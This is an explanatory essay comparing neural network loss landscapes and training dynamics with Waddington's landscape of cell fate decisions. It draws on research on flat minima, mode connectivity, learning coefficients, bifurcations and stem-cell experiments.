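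In experiments, central flows accurately predicted the long-term paths of neural networks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the flows can be calculated only for small networks and datasets, become less accurate as the learning rate increases, and may fail for networks with kinks in their formulas, such as those with the common ReLU units. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds that the sharpness in real gradient descent overshoots the limit of 2/η and oscillates before it settles, while the central flow holds it exactly at the limit. The paper's own equation reproduces the overshoot, but in weight space its path and the central flow's stay closer to each other than either does to the real path.

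### Whether a large model ever settles

The theory of flux assumes that training has reached a steady state. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that engineers usually train deep networks for only a few epochs, and a large language model may process most of its data just once.

In a river valley, the theory seems to hold in some directions and not in others. A weight's starting value stops mattering after about 1/(ηk) steps, where k is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.1, that is 10 steps if k = 1, but 10 million steps if k is one millionth, which is probably longer than the whole run. The bouncing between the walls can therefore reach a steady state while the movement along the river never does. In the toy loss, the river has no end, so x has no steady distribution.

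Training on fresh text also changes the noise. A network that fits every training example perfectly has no noise at the minimum, because each example's gradient is zero there. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) accordingly finds a steady state in networks too small to fit all their data. Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model always makes some errors and its gradients stay noisy. But the cancellation over an epoch that Adhikari and colleagues describe cannot build up across epochs if the model trains for only one. Feng and Tu's inverse pattern may therefore be weaker in such models.

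*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2019) gives a test for whether training has reached a steady state. If the average squared length of the weight vector has stopped changing under plain SGD, then the average of w·∇L must equal η/2 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. An engineer can measure both quantities during training, and if they differ, training has not reached a steady state. They can also match before it does, because slow movement in a few flat directions may contribute little to either one.

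For a large model, the steady-state equation reasonably approximates the height of the bouncing at a constant learning rate, but it is much less useful for predicting where the model ends up. Flux among the steep directions probably exists, since H and C need not commute, but the experiments above do not show that it affects what a model trained in a single pass learns.

### Walls that return the weights to their path

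Waddington's valley walls guide a disturbed embryo back to its normal course, and the river valley matches this closely. If the weights are pushed a distance y up a wall, each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηk while the weights keep moving downstream, so they rejoin the river further down than where they left it. Waddington's valley floor has no resting places, so a river is a better counterpart for it than a hollow.

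The protection covers only the steep directions, in which changing the weights noticeably harms the network's predictions. After a push along a flat direction, the network continues from its new position, and some of these pushes make no difference because the new weights compute the same function. Wen and colleagues also describe a single valley without neighbours, so their evidence supports the idea of walls but doesn't show that a ridge separates one kind of trained network from another.

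Waddington's heat shocks lasted a few hours, whereas SGD disturbs the weights at every step, so an engineer who wants them close to the river has to lower the learning rate. In Waddington's drawing, steeper walls also hold the ball more firmly. In training this is true only up to a curvature of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that, each step moves the weights further from the valley floor instead of returning them. How well a loss valley canalizes a network therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the shape of the surface.

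## Different weights that compute the same function

Each hollow in Waddington's drawing stands for one tissue and has one lowest point. In a loss landscape, the lowest points usually form curves or higher-dimensional surfaces, and a network can compute the same function at many of these points. A two-dimensional drawing can't show most of the ways the weights can change without changing the function, so each function appears to have only one possible set of weights.

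### A valley with a curved floor

Suppose that a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that f(x) = abx, and that the correct answer is x itself. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. This equation describes a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The network computes f(x) = x at points on this curve such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1).

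The walls are not equally steep along the curve. At a point where ab = 1, the Hessian is

H = [[b², 1], [1, a²]]

The valley's curvature is zero along its floor and a² + b² across it. The curvature across is therefore 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1).

Gradient flow never changes a² − b² in this network, so the starting weights determine where on the curve a run ends. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49). With finite steps, the endpoint also depends on the 2/η limit on curvature. When η = 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function.

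### Flat minima and new data

Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalise better, that is, make fewer errors on new data. The usual argument is that the weights at a flat minimum don't need to be precise, so the network can be described briefly, and a network with a short description is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness can change while the function stays the same. They studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling corresponds to moving along the curve ab = 1, and it can make the curvature arbitrarily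 large.

Other measures have similar problems. One is the highest loss within a fixed small distance of the minimum. For a distance of 0.1, this is about 0.011 at (1, 1) but about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where a step of that size can double b or reduce it to zero. Another is the volume of the connected low-loss region around the minimum. The strip where ab is within δ of 1 has an area of about 2.3 × 2δ between a = 1 and a = 10, and the same area again for each further factor of 10 in a, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so the measure cannot rank these minima.

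Flatter minima often generalise better in experiments, and the rescaling objection does not dispute this. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that one can construct sharp minima that generalise well, but replies to the objection by citing a comparison of more than 40 measures in which measures of sharpness best predicted performance on new data. The objection also doesn't rule out measures that stay the same when the weights are rescaled. For example, if the network computes abx and the correct answer is cx with c positive, the minima form the curve ab = c, and the flattest point on it has a curvature of 2c. That number depends only on the function, so rescaling the weights can't change it.

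Even so, flatness is a doubtful explanation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that flatness provably implies good generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks, but that for others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. In some of these other networks, algorithms that seek flat minima still found solutions that generalise well, so something other than flatness must have helped.

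*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that minima reached with large datasets tend to look sharp on the loss surface of a smaller dataset, yet generalise better than any flat minima the study observed. Sharpness may therefore help compare networks trained on the same data with similar methods, but it predicts generalisation poorly when the amount of data changes.

### Ridges between copies of one network

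Hidden units, the units between a network's input and output, have no fixed order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) writes out this symmetry for networks with many layers. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and each usually puts the network at a different point in weight space.

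A ridge can separate two copies of the same function. Suppose a network with two ReLU units has to output |x|, the absolute value of x. One unit can handle positive inputs, with an incoming weight of 1, and the other negative inputs, with an incoming weight of −1. Both have an outgoing weight of 1. In a second copy, the two units swap roles. Halfway along the straight line between the copies, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 at this midpoint and then falls back to 0. In a drawing of the landscape, this rise would look like a ridge between two different fates, even though both copies compute |x|.

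With only two units, no path of zero loss leads round the ridge, because each unit's incoming weight has to pass through zero and there is nothing to replace the unit when it does. A third, spare unit makes such a path possible:

1. While the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, give it an incoming weight of 1. The output doesn't change.
2. Gradually move the first unit's outgoing weight to the spare unit, which now handles positive inputs.
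3. Change the idle first unit's incoming weight to −1, and move the second unit's outgoing weight to it.
4. Change the idle second unit's incoming weight to 1, and move the spare unit's outgoing weight to it.

The original units have now swapped roles, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. Spare units like this are one reason to expect fewer isolated valleys in wide networks.

*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) studied paths between trained networks of realistic size. According to *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023), they found that a simple path connects the networks and that the training error stays low along the whole path. This property, called mode connectivity, is strong evidence against the idea that a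 ridge must separate two training runs.

However, networks along a low-loss path can still compute different functions. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended the paths to low-loss regions with several dimensions. Combining the predictions of networks from such a region was more accurate than combining those of separately trained networks. Combining predictions helps only if the networks disagree on some inputs, so these regions must contain networks that compute different functions.

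### Aligning units before comparing networks

The low-loss paths are usually curved. In the network f(x) = abx, the curve ab = 1 connects (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) at zero loss, but the straight line between them passes through (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is about 0.16. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes a stricter property, linear mode connectivity, in which the error stays nearly constant along the straight line. The two known ways to obtain it are training copies of one partly trained network and reordering the units of separately trained ones.

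*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match those of another. For the two copies of the |x| network, this means swapping the units back, which makes the weights identical and removes the ridge. Building on an idea from Entezari and colleagues (2021), the paper argues that a loss landscape often has nearly a single basin once one allows for all possible orders of the units. Reordering reduced the barrier to zero between two separately trained ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

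Mathematicians can prove part of this for some simple networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers linear networks whose layers are invertible square matrices. Their minima fall into separate pieces according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two units flips some of these signs, so every minimum has a low-loss path to some reordered version of any other. The curve ab = 1 has two branches for the same reason, but its network has only one hidden unit, so no swap can move a minimum from one branch to the other.

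Git Re-Basin includes a counterexample to the single-basin theory. Alignment also becomes harder with more than two networks, because reordering networks B and C to match A need not align B with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence shows only that suitable orders exist for each pair, whereas a single shared basin would require one order per network that works for all pairs at once. In its experiments with three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks became wider, so the stronger claim may hold for very wide ones.

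*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the method Ainsworth and colleagues proposed for merging many networks. The method moves each network towards the average of the others, but the average of unaligned networks may not lie in any basin. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity* found that a single reordering of units could align two runs throughout training, with low barriers between matching checkpoints. This matters for the comparison with development because two runs that look unrelated in weight space may be following the same route with their units in a different order.

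### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies statistical models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted one of its quantities to neural networks. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is less than c above it. As c shrinks towards zero, V(c) shrinks roughly as

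V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small coefficient means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights with little effect on the loss.

For the ordinary hollow L = a² + b², the weights with loss below c fill a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. For the valley L = ½(ab − 1)², they fill a strip along the curve with a width of about

2√(2c)/√(a² + b²)

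The area of any short piece of the strip is proportional to √c, so λ = ½. Dividing c by 100 shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but it shrinks at the same rate, so the coefficient is ½ at both points. Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply to the coefficient, because rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

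More generally, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and each flat direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, but it looks flat in the Hessian at the minimum because the curvature is zero along both kinds of direction. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives a fuller formula that multiplies c^λ by a power of −log c. This factor appears, for example, when the correct output of f(x) = abx is 0 for every x. The minima are then two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the region around the crossing is larger than √c alone would give.

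No one can measure V(c) directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues' method instead starts at the current weights w*, takes a random walk like the one behind the susceptibilities, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss on the random walk − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. Along a quadratic direction, the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, however steep the direction is, so the direction adds ½, as it should.

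In practice, the walk also needs a tether that pulls it back to w*, or it may wander off to a better minimum. If the tether has strength γ, a direction of steepness k adds only

½ × nβk/(nβk + γ)

With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, close to the settings Hoogland and colleagues describe for their language model, the estimate would be about 0.15 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1). The true coefficient is ½ at both points, so the tether brings back some of the dependence on curvature that the theory removes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that such walks can take many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a different estimate of local volume that needs few samples.

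### Degeneracy and stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look for stages in this coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. For n examples, Watanabe's theory says that the region around a minimum with average loss ℓ has a high probability when

nℓ + λ log n

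is low. Suppose that one minimum has an average loss lower by 0.01 but a coefficient higher by 10. The simpler minimum is more probable until about 9,100 examples, when the more accurate one overtakes it. The change is abrupt. If we ignore smaller terms, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 for the simpler minimum at 8,000 examples and about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000.

SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and it is an open question how closely it behaves like one. Hoogland and colleagues used the idea to look for stages in the training of two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One was the two-layer language model described earlier. The other had about 50,000 weights and solved regression problems, predicting the next output from a series of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. They marked the stage boundaries from the coefficient's curve, then separately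 checked what each network had learned.

| Network and training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated coefficient | What the network learned or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language, 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language, 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit |
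| Language, 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Rest of the induction circuit |
| Language, 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |
| Regression, 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess without using earlier examples |
| Regression, 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Inferring the rule from earlier examples |
| Regression, 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
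| Regression, 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Continued to become worse on such inputs |
| Regression, 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No major change found |

The match between the boundaries and the changes in behaviour is the best evidence that the coefficient measures something important. The coefficient can also reveal changes that barely affect the loss. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression network's loss fell by only 0.12, but its estimated coefficient fell by 56 as many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, went to zero. Measures based on the Hessian did not detect three of the four boundaries in this network. The language model went through the first four stages in all five runs with different random starts, although the last stage split further in three runs.

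The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum, and a network is usually not at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using a strong tether, but they consider it an open problem why this works. The boundaries also depend on how often they saved checkpoints, how much they smoothed the curve, and whether they measured time on a logarithmic scale.

The falling coefficients are a further difficulty. The Bayesian example above leads to higher coefficients, and the theory in which simple networks pass from one saddle to the next predicts growing complexity, so neither accounts for the stages in which the networks became simpler. The final version of the paper, from 2025, drops "drives" from its title and describes the results as "suggestive evidence" of a link. That wording is about right, because the experiments did not change the degeneracy to see whether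 development changed with it.

### A shared path through predictions

Comparing networks by their predictions avoids having to match their weights. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, image processing and random start, and saved 151,407 checkpoints.

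Each checkpoint gives every training image a probability for each of ten classes. Since the ten probabilities sum to one, 50,000 images make each checkpoint a point in 450,000 dimensions, however many weights the network has. Mao and colleagues measured the distances between these points and looked for a lower-dimensional map that preserved them. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances, and fifty for 98%. Architecture affected a network's path through this space the most, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while the random starting weights had little effect. A large ResNet followed almost the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of steps.

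Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because nearly all the networks start by giving each class about the same probability, and those that learn their training images perfectly end with nearly the same predictions. The middle of the path is more informative. The shortest route to the correct answers would improve the predictions for all images at the same rate, but the networks took a different one. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) supports this with an analysis of linear networks, arguing that the task itself makes the path low-dimensional.

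The shared path resembles one of Waddington's valleys more closely than anything the same study found in weight space. Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, which moved their predictions far from the usual start. Once trained on the correct labels, these networks soon joined the usual path. Runs with different random starts had no common path in weight space. They did not lie near any small set of directions, and each new start added directions of its own.

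### Separate basins and single outcomes

Two networks in separate basins can therefore represent the same outcome. If their weights differ only in the order of the units or in scale, they compute the same function, and the ridge between them has no counterpart in development. Counting basins in weight space would greatly overstate the number of fates a network can have.

Two networks that agree on the training data can still compute different functions. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, fully connected networks and large ResNets had median training errors of 1.5% and 0.0%, but median errors of 39.7% and 9.6% on new images. Networks with the same architecture made similar mistakes on new images. But the networks described earlier, which learned either to count parentheses or to check their nesting, show that a single architecture can lead to different functions with equally good training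 scores. An engineer looking for a fork in Waddington's sense therefore has to compare the networks' outputs on inputs for which the training data don't determine the output.

Two muscle cells never contain exactly the same amount of every gene product, but biologists still count them as one cell type because the differences matter little to what the cells do. This is reasonably similar to how a network's weights can drift along a flat valley floor without changing the function the network computes.

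The match is weaker for networks with reordered units. If cell types are attractors, the varied states of one type lie around the same attractor, whereas reordered copies of a network can lie far apart. Swapping the amounts of two gene products would usually change a cell, because each product acts on particular genes, but a hidden unit has no particular role until training gives it one. A large distance between clusters is therefore some evidence of different cell types when comparing gene activity, but hardly any evidence of different kinds of network when comparing weights.

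## How a cell's path branches

Waddington's drawing shows a ball, which represents a cell, rolling towards a fork. The fork may already be there, as most readers assume and as *From genes to patterns*, a review for developmental biologists, describes it. Signals from outside the cell can also change the surface while the ball rests in a valley. The cell may then take a new path because its old valley has divided or disappeared.

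An experimenter can hold the signals constant to begin telling a fixed surface from one that signals reshape. The cell still reaches the fork if the surface is fixed and slopes forward in time, but if a signal has to reshape the surface, the cell stays where it is until the signal changes.

### A valley that divides

The simplest equation for a dividing valley is

dx/dt = μx − x³

where x is the state of the cell and μ is a control parameter. This is the fork worked out earlier, with μ in place of a: one valley while μ is negative, and two, at √μ and −√μ, once it is positive. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation, because a plot of the rest points against μ looks like a handle with three prongs. The middle prong is the ridge between the valleys.

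Suppose μ rises slowly from −1 to 1. The cell starts at 0, which becomes a ridge once μ is positive, and it ends near 1 or −1 depending on which way noise pushes it. If μ then falls back to −1, the two valleys merge and the cell returns to 0 from either side, so the branching is reversible.

This kind of fork needs an exact balance between the two sides. Adding a small constant h to the rate gives

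dx/dt = h + μx − x³

With h = 0.01, the original valley never divides. It bends towards positive x as μ rises, and a separate valley appears on the negative side when μ reaches about 0.088. By then the floor of the original valley is at about x = 0.34, so without noise every cell goes to the positive side.

### A valley that disappears

In the equation

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

the control parameter tilts the surface instead of dividing it. At μ = 0 there are valleys at −1 and 1 with a ridge between them at 0. Raising μ moves the left valley and the ridge towards each other. At μ = 0.3 they are at about −0.79 and −0.34, and at μ ≈ 0.385 they meet at −0.58 and disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold. A cell in the left valley now has nowhere to rest, so it slides all the way to the right valley, near 1.15.

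Returning μ to zero restores the left valley, but the cell is now on the other side of the ridge and settles at 1. The cell returns to the left valley only when μ falls below −0.385. The table gives the cell's resting state as μ changes slowly in each direction.

| μ | Resting state while μ rises | Resting state while μ falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
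| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Between the two folds, the state depends on both the present and past values of μ, which is called hysteresis. If μ is the strength of a signal and zero means no signal, μ can't reach the negative value at which the cell would switch back, so removing the signal will never return the cell to its earlier state.

Whether the cell changes state also depends on how long the signal lasts. With μ at 0.5, a cell that starts at −1 needs about 5 units of time to reach x = 0, where the ridge will be once the signal ends. A signal that lasts 4 units leaves the cell in its old state, but a signal that lasts 6 units moves it to the new state.

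In their review of decision landscapes, Sáez and colleagues place both equations in one family, dx/dt = h + ax − x³. Changing h while a stays at 1 gives the hysteresis in the table. Changing a gives a pitchfork only if h is exactly zero, so any small disturbance spoils it. They infer that embryos, which develop reliably, should mostly avoid such finely balanced points. A cell can also move from the stable type at −1 to the one at 1 without an abrupt switch if the signals first lower a until only one valley remains, then change h, then raise a again.

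### Induction and lateral inhibition

Ferrell used this contrast to test Waddington's picture on two processes. One is induction, in which a signal makes a cell adopt a new fate. In his model, the cell commits when a valley disappears at a saddle-node bifurcation, which is irreversible in a way that the division of a valley is not. He concluded that Waddington's landscape is wrong for induction.

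Frog eggs behave this way. Ferrell and Xiong (2001), in *Bistability in cell signaling*, describe how the hormone progesterone makes an immature egg cell mature. At an intermediate dose, a given cell may or may not mature, but it passes through the states in between only briefly. Once mature, it stays mature after the hormone is gone. Under the first equation, where the valley divides, it could have returned to the immature state.

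In lateral inhibition, neighbouring cells compete by inhibiting each other. Suppose two cells each make a protein that lowers its production in the other, and let d be the difference between their amounts. If the cells are identical, exchanging them reverses the sign of d and changes nothing else, so the equation for d can't contain a constant like h. A pitchfork needs this exact symmetry. As the inhibition grows stronger, the state d = 0 becomes a ridge, and one cell ends up with more of the protein than the other. Ferrell therefore finds that lateral inhibition matches Waddington's dividing valley better.

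In this example, however, the ball represents the pair of cells, and the two valleys represent the same pair with the roles exchanged, like two copies of a network whose hidden units have swapped places. Rand and colleagues use a saddle with many unstable directions to describe lateral inhibition in a tissue of many cells. Sáez and colleagues explain that, because real neighbours are never quite identical, the tissue's path will miss that saddle but may still pass close to it.

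Even a symmetrical decision need not be reversible. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Differentiation, Dedifferentiation, Reprogramming and Transdifferentiation* models two genes that repress each other and activate themselves. With weak self-activation, one state divides into two as the repression grows. With strong self-activation, two new states appear far from the original one while it is still stable, and the original loses its stability later. The equation

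dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵

behaves in the same way. Its outer valleys appear at μ = −0.25, but a cell in the middle stays there until μ reaches zero, then goes to about 1 or −1. It returns only when μ falls below −0.25 again. Ferrell's link between branching and reversibility therefore holds for the simple pitchfork but not for every symmetrical fork.

Ferrell proposes a different landscape that has many valleys and ridges from the start. Induction removes some of them irreversibly, and competition between cells creates others. This landscape fits the frog egg much better than Waddington's hillside does, though it lacks the single valley at the top from which all the others descend.

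### Two ways to choose between two fates

Embryos often contain a progenitor cell, P, that can become either of two more specialized types, A or B. Sáez and colleagues argue that there are essentially two ways to arrange this decision so that small changes to the system don't disrupt it.

In a binary choice, the three valleys lie in a row with P in the middle, and a pass leads from P to each side. A signal can make the bottom of P's valley meet one of the passes, so that both disappear in a fold while the other pass remains. All the cells then leave through the same opening, which the signal determines. If the signal changes while the cells are on their way to B, they have to return to P before going to A.

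In a binary flip, valley P has only one pass out. The route beyond it leads down towards a second pass, between valleys A and B, but turns into one of these valleys before reaching that pass. A signal can shift the route until it turns into the other valley. At the moment of the flip, the route runs directly from the first pass to the second. All the valleys and passes can remain, and the flip doesn't affect a cell resting in P until the cell leaves. A flip is a global bifurcation, a change in where routes lead rather than in the rest points. A signal can cause a flip by changing the heights of the surface, but a change of metric can also cause one while every height stays the same.

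Noise has a much larger effect near a flip. Suppose the route passes the ridge between A and B at a distance m on A's side, and noise scatters the cells around the route in a bell curve with standard deviation s. Half the cells reach A when m = 0, about 84% when m = s, and about 98% when m = 2s. A signal that changes m can therefore set the proportions of the two types, whereas a binary choice sends nearly all the cells one way.

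A flip requires at least two dimensions. *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023) notes that Ferrell considered only one-dimensional potentials, so his comparison of dividing and disappearing valleys could not include flips.

Researchers can disagree about which arrangement a tissue uses. A few days after fertilization, a mouse embryo contains a cluster of cells that become either epiblast, which forms the body, or primitive endoderm, which forms supporting tissue. Sáez and colleagues cite work proposing that this decision has a structure like a binary choice. They also cite a separate model of the same two fates in cultured cells, which relies on symmetry between neighbours. In *A geometrical model of cell fate specification in the mouse blastocyst*, Raju and Siggia consider a flip the most plausible. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*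 adds that researchers have analysed relatively few systems this way, so it is unclear whether the theory's short list of bifurcations is enough.

### Testing both decisions on stem cells

In *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022) fitted a landscape to mouse embryonic stem cells and used it to try to predict new experiments. They varied two signals, WNT and FGF, over five days. By day 2 the cells resembled the epiblast. Without WNT they became anterior neural cells, which belong to the front of the nervous system. With WNT they became caudal epiblast, a progenitor from the tail end of the embryo. The caudal epiblast then produced either posterior neural cells for the spinal cord or mesoderm, a source of muscle and bone.

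The team measured five marker proteins in individual cells under 23 signalling conditions. A clustering program assigned a cell to a type if the probability was above 0.65, and otherwise counted it as in transition. This reduced each sample to a list of proportions. At days 4.5 and 5 the markers no longer separated the two neural types, so the team carried over the proportions of those types from day 4.

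In the early data, cells left the epiblast state together and went the same way, which suggested a binary choice landscape. They left the caudal epiblast state gradually, for a mixture of two fates, and longer exposure to WNT produced more mesoderm, which pointed to a binary flip landscape. The team joined the two landscapes at the caudal epiblast valley and fitted the resulting model, which had 20 adjustable parameters, to 343 measured proportions from seven conditions. They held back 196 proportions from four other conditions to test it.

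The fitted landscape had to include a memory of past WNT exposure. If WNT had been on for more than about 18 hours, it continued to affect the landscape's shape after it was turned off, and longer exposure made the effect last longer. A cell's position in the landscape and its present signals are therefore not enough to determine its future.

| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WNT on for 12 hours, then off | Cells on their way to caudal epiblast return to the epiblast state | Correct, but more cells stayed caudal than predicted |
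| WNT on for 12 hours, then two 3-hour breaks | About half become anterior neural, and almost no caudal epiblast remains at day 5 | Wrong: few became anterior neural, and many stayed caudal |
| Lower doses of WNT after day 3 | The surface changes in proportion to the dose | Close at a tenth of the full dose, but off by 40% for posterior neural cells at half the dose |
| WNT and FGF given at day 4 to anterior neural cells | They stay anterior | Correct |
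| WNT removed and FGF blocked | Caudal cells become posterior neural, while mesoderm stays mesoderm | Broadly correct, and clearer after 36 hours of WNT than after 24 |

The returning cells in the top row are good evidence for the geometry because the fitting data contained no cells that went back to the epiblast state. They match the toy calculation in which a signal ends before the cell passes the ridge.

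The model was less reliable about depths and timing. It had made the caudal epiblast valley too shallow, so brief breaks in WNT emptied it in simulation but not in the dish. The team refitted the model with those results, which deepened the valley, and replaced the proportional dose response with an S-shaped one. Better agreement after these changes is weak evidence for the model, because the team had already used the results to fit it. The last two tests are stronger evidence, because the team had not fitted the model to either condition.

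The caudal epiblast valley stays shallow even after the refit, and noise carries cells out of it at a roughly constant rate. *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* instead assumes that a barrier has to disappear before a cell can change fate. The team suggests that a leaky valley suits the growing embryo, which must keep a stock of progenitors at its tail while steadily turning some of them into trunk.

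Other researchers had proposed a pitchfork bifurcation for this second decision. The team objects that a pitchfork would require a symmetry between spinal cord and mesoderm, and they see no obvious reason for one. They also object that, in a pitchfork, the cells would keep their fates only while the signal lasted.

### Recognizing a real branch

Two cell types in a sample can mean that a cell's path has branched, or only that some cells have matured sooner than others. *A dynamical systems treatment of transcriptomic trajectories in hematopoiesis*, a study of how blood cells form, separates a decision between two lineages from maturation, in which one cell type turns into another. Waiting helps to tell them apart, because both types remain after a decision, whereas in maturation the cells of the earlier type eventually turn into the later one.

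The two outcomes also need a separatrix between them. An experimenter can look for one by giving cells a signal for different lengths of time and then returning them all to the same conditions. If there is a separatrix, cells on one side of it go back, cells on the other go on, and few stay in between. The return to the same conditions is essential, since cells under different signals may differ only because their surfaces do. *Gene-free methodology for cell fate dynamics during development* similarly defines a committed cell as one that reaches its normal fate without further signals.

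Finally, some control should change how many cells take each branch, as the dose of WNT does for spinal cord and mesoderm. The experimenter also has to count divisions and deaths, because a signal that makes mesoderm cells divide faster would raise their share without changing which branch any cell takes.

The networks that learned either to count parentheses or to check their nesting meet two of these conditions. They ended with different rules, and changing the training data changed how many learned each one. Training them from scratch does not locate a separatrix, but an engineer could locate one by briefly switching partly trained networks to different data, returning them to the original data, and measuring how long the switch must last for them to finish with the other rule.

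## Plateaus and saddles in network training

A network's loss often stays nearly level for a long time and then drops within a few steps. A saddle could cause both the plateau and the drop, because the weights change slowly near a saddle and faster as they move away. Researchers have worked this idea out in most detail for networks that start with very small weights, which can pass close to one saddle after another, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

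### Two modes, one after the other

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The network's inputs are independent, and each has an average square of 1. The correct first output is three times the first input, and the correct second output equals the second input. The task therefore has two modes, each pairing an input direction with an output direction. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the task's singular values.

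Let each hidden unit handle one mode, with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. The unit then multiplies its input by a = uv, the strength of the mode. For a mode with singular value s, gradient flow gives

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the strength changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Strength grows almost exponentially while a is small and levels off as a approaches s. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, give the solution for a starting strength a₀:

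a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The loss is ½(3 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)². The table follows a run in which both strengths start at 10⁻⁶.

| Time | First mode (s = 3) | Second mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.00015 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

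The first mode reaches half its final strength at a time of about 2.5 and the second at about 6.9. In between, the loss stays close to 0.5, because the weights are near a saddle with strengths (3, 0). The second mode keeps growing throughout the plateau, but it is too small to affect the loss.

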